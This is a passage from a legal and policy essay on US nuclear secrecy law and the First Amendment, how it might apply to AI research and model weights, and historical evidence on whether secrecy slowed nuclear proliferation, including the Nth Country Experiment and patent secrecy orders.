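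Courts have had few chances to settle such questions for people outside government. In 2006 a federal judge in Virginia allowed the prosecution of two lobbyists under the Espionage Act for passing on secrets that officials had told them. But he required strict proof of their state of mind, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2009. Mark and Scher write that such cases are rare partly because a public trial may reveal more secrets than the original leak. When the government does prosecute, it often chooses the Espionage Act even if the documents contain Restricted Data. It did so in 2008 with Ben-Ami Kadish, an American accused of giving Israel about 150 documents, some on nuclear weapons.

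People who sign secrecy agreements with the government have much less protection. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim in the lawsuit that the book contained secrets, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him give up his profits. In 1972, an appeals court upheld an order requiring another former officer, Victor Marchetti, to submit his writing for review, but it allowed the government to censor only classified information that was not yet public.

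Because this duty comes from a promise and a position of trust, the government does not have to prove immediate and irreparable damage. The same reasoning cannot support a rule for people who made no such promise, such as Morland or a student who works out a weapon principle at home. It also does not automatically cover staff at an AI company, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement is a promise to the employer, which can release them from it.

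### Bomb-making instructions and the speaker's intent

Congress took a different approach in 1999, when it passed section 842(p) of Title 18, the federal criminal code. The section covers information on making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. It is a crime to distribute this information intending that someone use it in a federal crime of violence, or to give it to a particular person knowing that the person intends such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

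Suppose three people share the same page of instructions. A chemistry teacher posts it online to warn hobbyists about dangerous mixtures. A man mails it to his cousin, who has told him about a plan to bomb a courthouse. An extremist posts it with an appeal to attack courthouses. The man and the extremist have committed crimes under section 842(p), but the teacher has not, even if she realises that a stranger might misuse the page. If the page described part of a nuclear weapon, though, it could be Restricted Data, and the teacher might be prosecuted for sharing it with reason to expect harm.

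The law on speech that helps criminals supports the distinction Congress drew. The Supreme Court protects people who advocate breaking the law unless they are inciting imminent crime and are likely to succeed. Instructions are not advocacy, though, and courts have long allowed people to be punished for speech that helps a crime. The leading case on published instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher conceded, for that stage of the case, that it had intended to help criminals, and the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect it from the lawsuit. The judges added that liability might be unconstitutional in some contexts if a publisher merely foresaw or knew that readers could misuse its information.

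A rule that depends on intent is therefore easier to defend under the First Amendment than the born-secret rule, but it gives little protection against carelessness. A person who posts a dangerous formula out of vanity does not violate section 842(p). Neither does a company that releases a model's weights to help students, even if the model can also help poisoners. Congress designed the born-secret rule for cases where disclosure does the same damage whatever the motive, so the rule also restricts many people who mean no harm.

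### Source code in the appeals courts

Programmers usually write source code, which is text that trained people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In the 1990s American export rules required a licence to send encryption software abroad and counted posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the source code, for a set of instructions in English and, until it changed its mind in 1995, for his academic paper.

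Bernstein won by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, 1999). The majority compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs, because cryptographers use it to explain methods to one another precisely. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did. The majority replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give officials power over speech.

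The majority then found the licensing system unconstitutional. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited their discretion. The rules set no firm deadline once an application went to the President, and an applicant could not appeal to a court. The judges took their requirements from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case in which the Supreme Court required a licensing system to provide quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and to make the censor prove his case.

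The procedure for Restricted Data meets the same requirements somewhat better than the export rules do. Its seven criteria give an author more guidance than the phrase "national security" does, and the government has to go to court to stop an unwilling publisher. But the term "undue risk" leaves officials a great deal of discretion, and the secrecy lasts until they decide to end it.

The *Bernstein* decision was narrower than its reputation suggests. The majority wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive", and in a footnote gave no opinion on whether object code deserves the same protection as source code. Mark and Scher incorrectly report that the court held object code unprotected. The program in the case, Snuffle, was also unusually harmless. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out a component it needed to encrypt anything. The government never argued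 that publishing it would directly and immediately endanger the nation, so the judges did not have to apply the exception for such dangers.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics use source code to express ideas, but thought that most people want encryption software because it keeps their messages secret. He considered exporting it more like conduct than speech, and thought Bernstein should have challenged the rules only as they applied to him.

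The majority opinion stopped being binding precedent within five months. In an order dated 30 September 1999 (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*), the Ninth Circuit's chief judge withdrew the opinion and announced that a larger panel would rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* instead reports that the government planned further changes to the export rules and in January 2000 added an exemption for publicly available encryption code. Later judges have still cited the opinion for its reasoning.

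Two other appeals courts have issued decisions that still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit heard the case of a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The export rules required a licence for this, but not for printing the same code in a textbook. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and sent the case back to the trial court.

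*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech. But it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did to a disc and not any idea it conveyed. Someone could use the program to copy a film without understanding its code.

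Mark and Scher find that courts have usually followed this approach since *Bernstein*. Judges disagree about whether software is speech, but they have mostly upheld rules aimed at its function. Mark and Scher's examples include a registration rule for sellers of trading software, limits on computer files for 3D-printed guns, and an indictment for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. A cryptographer's source code explains how a method works, but people can use a finished program without understanding the method.

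### A list of numbers

Model weights are much harder for people to read than source code. A programmer with a little training can follow a short Python program, but even an expert has to run a model or analyse it with other software to learn anything from its weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine.

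Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not speech merely because researchers learn things from them, or because publishing them could be said to communicate information about the model. He draws on an argument from another law professor, Orin Kerr. A locksmith learns more from a new padlock than from a written description of it, but that does not make padlocks speech. If everything that conveys information about itself were speech, the First Amendment would cover all human conduct.

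Scientific data is a harder comparison. The raw output of a seismograph is also a list of numbers that few people can interpret by eye, and a court might well protect a scientist who publishes it. Rozenshtein concedes the similarity but replies that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. This seems right for most downloads, but it is less convincing when a research group publishes a small model so that others can study how it works internally.

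Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion and compare weights with object code. The comparison settles less than they suggest, because the *Bernstein* majority did not decide whether object code is protected, and the trial judge in the same case had held that it is. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit remarked that experienced programmers can read object code and often do. A better argument for their conclusion is that weights are harder to read than object code, which an engineer can at least trace step by step.

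However, the born-secret rule makes it harder for the government to rely on this argument, because the government would be classifying a weights file for what a person could learn from it about weapons. The DVD program in *Corley* did its damage without teaching its users anything, whereas a model's explanation of a weapon does no damage until somebody understands it and acts on it. In *Holder* the Supreme Court treated the ban on training terrorist groups as a restriction on content because it depended on what the speakers wanted to communicate. The government would have to argue both that the file is mere machinery and that it is "data concerning" weapon design. The argument from function works better for a model that can break into computer systems by itself, because that harm does not depend on what a reader learns.

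### Classifying a paper or licensing a release

Unlike weights, research papers and the source code used to train models are plainly meant for human readers. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. They think it also protects training algorithms, which engineers write, discuss and study in graduate courses. A law making such research secret would therefore be what they call a classic prior restraint, a direct ban on publication, and the government would have to meet Stewart's standard.

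In 2025 they doubted that it could. They thought that when the government defended nuclear secrecy, it had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons do, but that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They found no clear precedent for stopping speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. They advised legislators to write the justification for a prior restraint into any law that classifies AI research.

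Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing models would be easier to defend. A company would have to show that a model was safe before offering it to the public as a download or an online service. If courts decide that weights are not speech, the First Amendment may not apply to the release of a file. If courts decide that weights are speech, Mark and Scher would treat the licence as an administrative prior restraint. Such a restraint can be lawful if it has clear standards, quick decisions and review by a judge, and if the government has to justify a refusal.

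The law would still need careful drafting. Mark and Scher hope that courts would treat many safety tests as content-neutral, since a test might check whether a model deceives its operators or seeks power. But they accept that a test for instructions on biological weapons would probably be content-based and face strict scrutiny. Even a content-neutral licensing system might still be unlawful. The *Bernstein* majority thought that a licensing system could be an unlawful prior restraint, whatever its purpose, if officials could refuse licences as they pleased.

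Congress would also have to pass a new law, because no agency now has clear authority to classify AI research or license the release of models. The Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to secure supplies for national defence, is a poor basis for restricting what companies release.

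Mark and Scher's study is an early attempt at this kind of analysis. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff supervised the study, published it on a page titled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025). The institute describes it as a mentored project outside its team's expertise and a starting point for future work. The mistake about object code is a good reason to take that caveat seriously. But the main distinction between papers and weights does not depend on that mistake, since Rozenshtein read *Bernstein* correctly and made the same distinction.

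### Readers, users and the model's answers

Even if a company has no right to publish weights, other people may have a right to what the model produces, because the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The ruling protected the Americans who wanted to read the material, even though the foreign senders may have had no constitutional rights. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar whom Mark and Scher cite, applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that readers' rights protect a model's output even though the model is not a person.

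Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison reject this argument in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025). They hold that a model intends nothing, so its output is not speech, and that users cannot have a right to receive speech that does not exist. If they are right, the government could regulate a chatbot's answers much as it regulates other products. Their argument is strongest for text that nobody asked for or shaped, and weaker when a person uses a model to draft a pamphlet, since that person certainly intends to say something. Mark and Scher would deny speech rights to the model but protect people who use it to express themselves.

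Other writers expect courts to go further. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a majority of the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgment when they decide which posts to show. A company that trains a model to prefer some answers to others arguably does something similar. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a separate opinion that the protection might weaken if a company leaves such choices to an AI system, because they are then less directly connected to a human decision.

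Trial courts have started to face the question. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled in a lawsuit against Character Technologies over the suicide of a teenager who had talked with its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned compensation for harm, not a government order to keep information secret.

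For open-weight models, the dispute is about access. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have a right to use AI models. He compares a model with a video game, which the government cannot ban even though the game's object code is not protected. But he points out that most people use models through a company's website and never need the weights, so a rule against downloads would leave them other ways to get the same answers. This reply is persuasive for ordinary users, but less so for someone who needs a private copy, such as a researcher who wants to alter the model. It is also less persuasive for everyone if the government restricts the online service too.

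Organisations that favour open models have raised the First Amendment in comments to a Commerce Department agency. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that it limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of such models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) advised more cautiously that the agency might have to tailor its policies to satisfy the First Amendment. The question was still open in April 2026, when Trevino and Nikolich (2026) asked in *Securing the Weights* whether weights are protected expression. In mid-2026, the same year as a government order on Anthropic's models, the policy writer Dean Ball called for test cases on the creation, distribution and use of advanced AI. He also asked who outside the AI companies would have standing (the legal right to bring such a suit), in remarks reprinted by thezvi in *The Once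 And Future Fable #5*.

The Supreme Court's January 2025 decision in *TikTok v. Garland* suggests how a well-drafted control might survive a First Amendment challenge. The Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it barred in the United States. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data had nothing to do with what people said on the app. Congress could perhaps use the same argument to defend a rule on securing all powerful models against theft. It would have more trouble defending a rule that made a model's weights secret because the model could explain nuclear weapons, since that rule would depend on what the model could say.

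## Judging whether secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

A restriction on speech is easier to defend if it achieves something, so judges and legislators both need to know whether nuclear secrecy kept the bomb from spreading. The simplest evidence is the number of countries with nuclear weapons, which is nine today. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University.

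The small number of nuclear-armed states is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because many other factors also limited the spread of weapons. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and lets international inspectors check their nuclear material. Supplier countries restricted exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. Many states that could have built a bomb had a nuclear-armed ally and saw no need for their own. A bomb is also expensive and, as Judge Warren conceded in the *Progressive* case, requires a large industry. These factors might have kept the number low even if the designs had been public.

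Individual programmes make better evidence. Secrecy clearly worked if a programme went wrong because others withheld a fact it needed. Probably the best example is the German wartime mistake about graphite, which American physicists could have corrected by publishing. Secrecy mattered less if a country had the information and still failed to build a bomb.

Whether a missing fact delays a country also depends on what else it is waiting for. Suppose a country needs *D* years to design a weapon, *M* years to obtain the nuclear material and *A* years to build the device once it has both. If the first two jobs go on side by side, the total time is

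*T* = max(*D*, *M*) + *A*

where max(*D*, *M*) is the larger of the two. With invented numbers, let *D* be 3, *M* be 8 and *A* be 1, so the bomb takes 9 years. If secrecy raises *D* from 3 to 5, the bomb still takes 9 years, because the designers simply finish before the material arrives. But if the country can buy or steal the material within a year, secrecy raises the total from 4 years to 6.

### The Nth Country Experiment

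In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how hard it was to design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The name referred to the unknown next country to get the bomb. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, describes how a few capable physicists who knew nothing about weapons tried to produce a "credible" design for a small nation. The yield had to be large enough to matter militarily.

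David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, a physicist doing his Army service, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their earlier research was on radioactive decay, solids and liquid helium. Dobson had never regularly attended a course in nuclear physics. Selden recalled trying hard at his interview to show what he knew about the subject, and finding it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

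The three physicists could use anything unclassified, including the laboratory's libraries and computers. A committee of Livermore staff played the part of the country's support groups and supplied calculations and technical results on request. It answered only the questions they asked, even when it could see that they were pursuing the wrong approach. These exchanges were all in writing, because a surprised look from a weapons designer might have given something away. The physicists also recorded chance remarks by colleagues that might have been leaks, and noted that the same remarks would have meant nothing coming from someone who knew nothing about weapon design.

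They had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted the final report a year later. The experiment ended on 10 April 1967 with a hypothetical test and a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". It took about three person-years of work over nearly three calendar years. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, estimate that almost half of that work went into writing reports.

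The experiment was itself subject to the born-secret rule. The physicists needed security clearances even to work from public sources, because anything they deduced about weapons would be Restricted Data. Afterwards, the government treated the fact that they had succeeded using only open sources as unclassified, but almost any further detail was secret. When the Energy Department released the reports decades later, it removed the list of published works that the physicists had read.

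### Would the design have worked?

Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, assessed the design. Most of their critique remains secret, but the released parts are fairly unenthusiastic. Livermore's own calculations disagreed with two of the designers' figures, and the assessors thought that confidence in the predicted yield was "unwarranted". The designers had chosen the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting. The assessors criticised this choice and pointed out that a real government might have preferred quick results.

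Dobson recalled a more favorable spoken verdict. After the last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told the participants that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, finds this too vague to rely on. He suspects the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, and concludes that there is no evidence the design was a success.

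Documents the National Security Archive has posted since then weaken that conclusion somewhat. In the 1968 briefing, which the 1969 report reproduces, Frank told officials with clearances that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the result "a workable nuclear weapons design". Livermore's experts therefore seem to have thought the device would explode. Wellerstein is still right that outsiders cannot check the yield, and that American and Soviet designers based their confidence on many real tests.

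The experiment is also narrower than headlines suggest. The organisers set aside treaties, the production of nuclear material, engineering and fabrication. They told the physicists to assume that "any material may be fabricated in any shape". The result therefore estimates only *D*, and slightly underestimates it, because a real team would have had to check whether its workshops could make the parts.

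The three physicists were also in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. They had one advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, since they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. But written questions wasted a good deal of their time, and they had no experienced colleagues to criticise their ideas. A country that cared about the result would probably have used more people.

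The experiment left out the work of producing plutonium. According to the released appendix on costs, a plant to do this would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, employ several hundred people and cost about $10 million a year to run. If "several hundred" means 300, the plant would use a hundred times as much labour in one year as the whole design effort did.

### Where the ideas for hydrogen bombs came from

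The Livermore physicists were less confident about hydrogen bombs. They wrote that they saw no way to design a credible one without testing, but that they had once felt the same about the simpler weapon, so further study might change their minds. The history of the countries that built hydrogen bombs shows that the central ideas could spread in several ways, only some of which secrecy rules could have blocked.

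Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union during and after the war, and for decades he was the obvious suspect for passing it the secret of the hydrogen bomb. *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (The New York Times, 1990) reports that many experts had since concluded that Fuchs passed on early American work without knowing it was badly flawed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) quotes a historical memorandum in which Hans Bethe argued that a Soviet programme based on this information "must have led to the same failure". The Americans found the successful approach long after Fuchs had left, so he could hardly have given it away.

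Two writers, Hirsch and Mathews, suggested that the United States revealed the idea by testing it. The 1952 explosion threw debris into the atmosphere that a good laboratory might have been able to interpret. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reports that when they asked Bethe whether the fallout could have tipped off the Soviets, he immediately said yes. Bethe was confirming that this was possible, but he could not have known whether it happened. The magazine adds that their account received mixed reviews.

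A later theory again attributes the Soviet hydrogen bomb to espionage. In *The Nuclear Express* (2009), the former weapons designer Thomas Reed and the Los Alamos physicist Danny Stillman blamed an unnamed Soviet agent at the laboratory. They argued that a two-word phrase could have conveyed the secret, according to the Harvard Gazette (2009), which covered a panel discussion of the claim. Historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

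The date of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb is also unclear. In August 1953 the Soviets exploded a thermonuclear device, which Andrei Sakharov helped develop, that was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. American experts usually say it was not a "true" hydrogen bomb because it did not work like the American ones. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) attributes this habit partly to national feeling. If the 1953 device counts, Soviet scientists built a hydrogen bomb without the secret behind the American design.

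Other countries mostly developed the hydrogen bomb themselves. Britain lost access to American nuclear information after the 1946 Act and tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957. China tested one in June 1967, and Chinese accounts credit the country's own physicists. The Livermore team, working from news reports, had written in December 1966 that China might test a thermonuclear weapon within about a year. French scientists had the right idea by 1967 but were unsure of it, and French participants later said that a hint from a British official had confirmed it. France tested its bomb in 1968.

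A rule binding private citizens would have made little difference in any of these cases. If there was a second spy at Los Alamos, he was an insider who was already breaking the law. Classification could not stop foreign scientists from studying fallout, and American law did not govern what Chinese physicists worked out for themselves.

Howard Morland's 1979 article in *The Progressive*, the rule's most famous target, also seems to have done little damage. Nobody has publicly traced a later hydrogen bomb programme to it. India claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, though many outside experts doubt it, and North Korea claimed the same in 2016 and 2017. Countries do not disclose what their weapons scientists read, so the lack of a known link is only modest evidence that the article was harmless. But the government's witnesses predicted that the article would substantially speed up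 such programmes, and no public evidence of that has appeared in over four decades.

### Designs sold with equipment

In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took secret centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands, where he worked for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Pakistan used the designs to build an enrichment plant, but it also needed parts from foreign suppliers and years of work by its own engineers. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

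Libya bought centrifuges and components, and also received drawings of a nuclear weapon. It gave up its programme in December 2003 and handed over the drawings soon afterwards. By then it had held them for some time without coming close to a bomb. The drawings had shortened *D* in the formula, but *M* was as long as ever because Libya had never managed to enrich a useful amount of uranium.

The network's customers paid mainly for equipment and for help in using it, which suggests that they did not expect documents alone to be enough. The American secrecy rule also had almost no bearing on the trade. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission had worried about what centrifuge technology private American companies might invent, but the designs that spread came from a European company's files, and the weapon drawings were reportedly Chinese.

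### Secrets in the public archives

Governments also release secrets by accident. In 1998 Congress ordered a search for nuclear secrets in historical records that officials had already declassified. Between 1999 and 2006, the Energy Department reviewed 204 million pages at the National Archives and found 2,766 documents containing classified nuclear information (Aftergood 2006, *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*). The review cost nearly $22 million, or almost $8,000 for each document found.

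The results varied widely from one batch of files to another. The table's first and third rows come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2001) and *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007). The second row comes from Aftergood's article, and the last comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply*.

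| Report | Pages examined | Pages with classified nuclear information | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2001 | 100 million | 840 | 1 in 119,000 |
| August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |
| A later check | 2.5 million | 9 | 1 in 280,000 |

The 2007 report describes 1,193 pages found in such a search. Of these, 339 contained Restricted Data, including information about weapon design, and the other 854 contained Formerly Restricted Data, such as old stockpile numbers and storage sites. The pages came from 515 documents in State Department and Army files of the 1950s and 1960s, and 307 of those documents had wrong or missing secrecy markings. A reviewer at another agency may not know that an unmarked page contains nuclear secrets.

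The Department argued that even papers this old could do harm, because early designs are often simpler and would suit a country trying to build its first weapon. This is a good argument for protecting the design pages, but it hardly applies to the larger number of pages about where the Army once kept its weapons. The Department also withdrew all 515 documents in full, so the public lost access to about 8,000 pages that contained nothing classified.

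There is no report on whether a foreign government had copied any of the pages. William Burr of the National Security Archive thought the effort to recover design information was understandable, but he doubted that an adversary would have found a few pages among many millions.

### The Iraqi documents of 2006

The Iraqi documents were much easier to find. In March 2006 the Bush administration opened a website of papers captured in Iraq. Republicans in Congress had urged it to do so because they wanted the public to understand the threat Saddam Hussein had posed. The papers came from 48,000 boxes, according to *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad, 2006). About a dozen of the posted papers dealt with Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War and included diagrams and equations. One was 51 pages long, and experts called the set "a basic guide to building an atom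 bomb" (*US posted Iraqi nuclear bomb documents on Internet*, The Daily Star, 2006).

About two weeks before the site closed, scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained, and officials removed two documents. Then the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear material, protested privately to an American ambassador. Its officials feared that the papers could help countries such as Iran, according to *U.S. Reveals WMD Secrets* (2006). The government shut the site on 2 November, after the *New York Times* asked about the complaints.

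The Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* points out that officials had reviewed and cleared the documents before posting them. The government had gone to court over a magazine article in 1979, and now it had put weapons research online itself. Closing the site could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

The documents are also evidence of the limits of written knowledge. The Iraqi scientists who wrote them worked in a large, well-funded state programme, but they had not built a bomb, or produced enough material for one, when the Gulf War stopped their work.

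### What secrecy cost

In *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, Burr also complained that reviewers of archival records blacked out the number of missiles the United States had during the Cold War. Those figures, such as the total of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, had been public for decades. Deleting them protected nothing and took time that reviewers could have spent on real design secrets.

*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a later chapter of Quist's book on classification, describes more serious harms. It attributes much of the public's loss of trust in the Atomic Energy Commission during the 1950s and 1960s to unnecessary secrecy about radioactive fallout. People who lived near test sites could not judge their own danger without facts that only the government had. Part 1045 now presumes that information solely about health and safety is open, but this change came too late to restore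 the Commission's credibility.

Secrecy can also lead officials into technical mistakes, because fewer people check the work. Few of the people cleared to read a secret report may be experts in its subject, and those experts may work on the project and want it to continue. The chapter's clearest example is the British navy, which secretly chose an inferior system for aiming its guns in 1912 and 1913 and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland. Good scientists also like to publish, which was a problem for nuclear laboratories. The Atomic Energy Commission said in 1949 that secrecy was hampering recruitment, and a 1970 Defense Department report made a similar complaint about secret laboratories.

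Secrecy led countries to duplicate each other's research on controlled fusion, which aims to produce energy rather than explosions. A reviewer of Wellerstein's book recalls in Inference that he needed a clearance just to attend a seminar on fusion. After the government declassified the subject, American scientists presented their results at a conference in Geneva, where British and Soviet scientists presented similar work. The reviewer thought the Russians had more to teach the Americans than the other way round. In this case secrecy protected very little and kept American researchers from learning something useful.

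Defenders of secrecy see a benefit in forcing adversaries to duplicate work. *Some Adverse Impacts* itself notes that one purpose of classification is to make adversaries spend their own resources on getting the same information. But a rule that covers an entire subject also forces allies, private companies and other American laboratories to repeat the work. The government can reduce this duplication by sharing information with people it trusts, but that gives more people a chance to leak it.

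### The value of delay

Defenders of nuclear secrecy, few of whom claim that it can last for ever, argue that a country which gets the bomb ten years later is less dangerous in the meantime and may never get it at all. In that time its government may fall, its budget may shrink, or inspectors or spies may discover the programme. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has a 10 percent chance each year of ending for such reasons. If secrecy adds two years to it, the chance that it ends during those two years is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. A modest delay could therefore keep some countries from ever getting the bomb.

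The wartime case fits this argument. The Manhattan Project needed to stay ahead of Germany for only a few years, and keeping the graphite measurement secret helped it do so. In 1945 the Tolman committee also saw more value in short-term than long-term secrecy, and it expected the balance to change as outside knowledge grew and the international situation developed.

However, secrecy is useful only if it causes a real delay, and in science the delay is often short. *Some Adverse Impacts* gives the example of early 1939, when groups in New York, Paris and the Soviet Union all found within a few weeks that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Keeping one group's paper secret would have gained very little time. Even for wartime research, a 1946 report on the country's scientific effort concluded that "the best security lies in speed, in achievement, rather than in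 secrecy", and found that the enemy had often discovered closely guarded techniques independently.

The two-year delay in the example also disappears if the country is waiting for material anyway. Secrecy about design is therefore most useful against a country or group that has found a quick way to get nuclear material. Selden worried about such a case after the attacks of September 2001. He thought a terrorist group could build a weapon if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

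### Paper, material and skill

In the 1968 briefing, Frank recalled that many people after the war had believed the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He accepted that stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts, but thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer. The National Security Archive connects his remark to what sociologists call tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and from colleagues and can't fully write down. In weapons work, it includes judging whether to trust a calculation and getting parts to behave as the drawings require. A new team has to develop much of this skill itself, even with good documents.

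The evidence suggests that the difficulty of getting nuclear material did more than secrecy to keep countries from building a first, simple bomb, although nobody can measure exactly how much each contributed. Three physicists produced a plausible design in three person-years, while Iraq and Libya had design documents but never built a bomb. The National Security Archive calls access to nuclear material the most significant barrier, though it agrees with the Energy Department that design information deserves special protection. Secrecy probably did more to slow the spread of advanced weapons, because their designers depend on results from tests that outsiders cannot repeat cheaply.

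Nuclear secrecy therefore had a large margin for error, because building a bomb also took material and skill. Even if officials left a weapons report on a library shelf for years, or posted Iraqi research online, a reader would still need a uranium or plutonium plant and people who knew how to run it. A similar leak would be far more dangerous in a field where the materials are cheap and the skill is common, or where the written information alone can do the harm. Secrecy would matter more in such a field, but the nuclear record gives little reason to expect that the secrets would be kept.

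## Trying to extend the rule to cryptography and biology

Outside the nuclear field, American officials have come closest to controlling private research in cryptography and biology. In 1978 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wanted more power over private work on cryptography. In 2011 government advisers urged two journals to leave important details out of papers on bird flu. Congress passed no law like the Atomic Energy Act for either field.

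### A secrecy order for each invention

The government already had one power over private ideas on any subject. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order inventors to keep an invention secret, and it withholds the patent while the order lasts. Congress first allowed such orders in 1917, but only during wartime.

Patent Office staff with security clearances compare applications with lists of sensitive subjects and show any that match to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Office must issue a secrecy order. An inventor who wilfully discloses the invention anyway can face two years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the Office received 107,409 applications in fiscal 1979, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 orders.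 Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried secrecy markings, so at most 43 were unexpected.

Under the Act, unlike the born-secret rule, an invention stays unrestricted until an official has read about it and asked for a secrecy order. Each order expires after a year unless the agency renews it, although a national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 suspended this limit until 1979. Most importantly, the Act covers only people who apply for a patent, so it never applies to an inventor who publishes in a journal instead.

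The two systems are more alike once a secrecy order exists. The Patent Office held that an order covered the invention itself, even if the inventor abandoned the application. By July 1980 the military's patent board and its predecessor had requested 41,432 orders in 40 years, and no court had reviewed whether one was justified. David Pelton Moore had interested the United Mine Workers in financing his rubber-based explosive. He testified that an order in 1956 ended the union's interest. He never learned which agency had requested the order.

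### The cipher device and the voice scrambler

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device on 21 April 1978. The order gave no reasons. He had already described some of the work in a grant proposal and in a technical report that his department may have sent to anyone who asked. The order required him to name the people who had received the report, and he worried that he might have to prove he hadn't leaked anything. At about the same time, the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai and two colleagues, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones.

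After newspapers reported the cases, the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the first order a bureaucratic mistake, because Davida's material had already appeared in print. He had approved the second himself after his reviewers disagreed, because he believed uncertainty should favour national security. The current nuclear regulation, Part 1045, has the opposite rule for cases of significant doubt.

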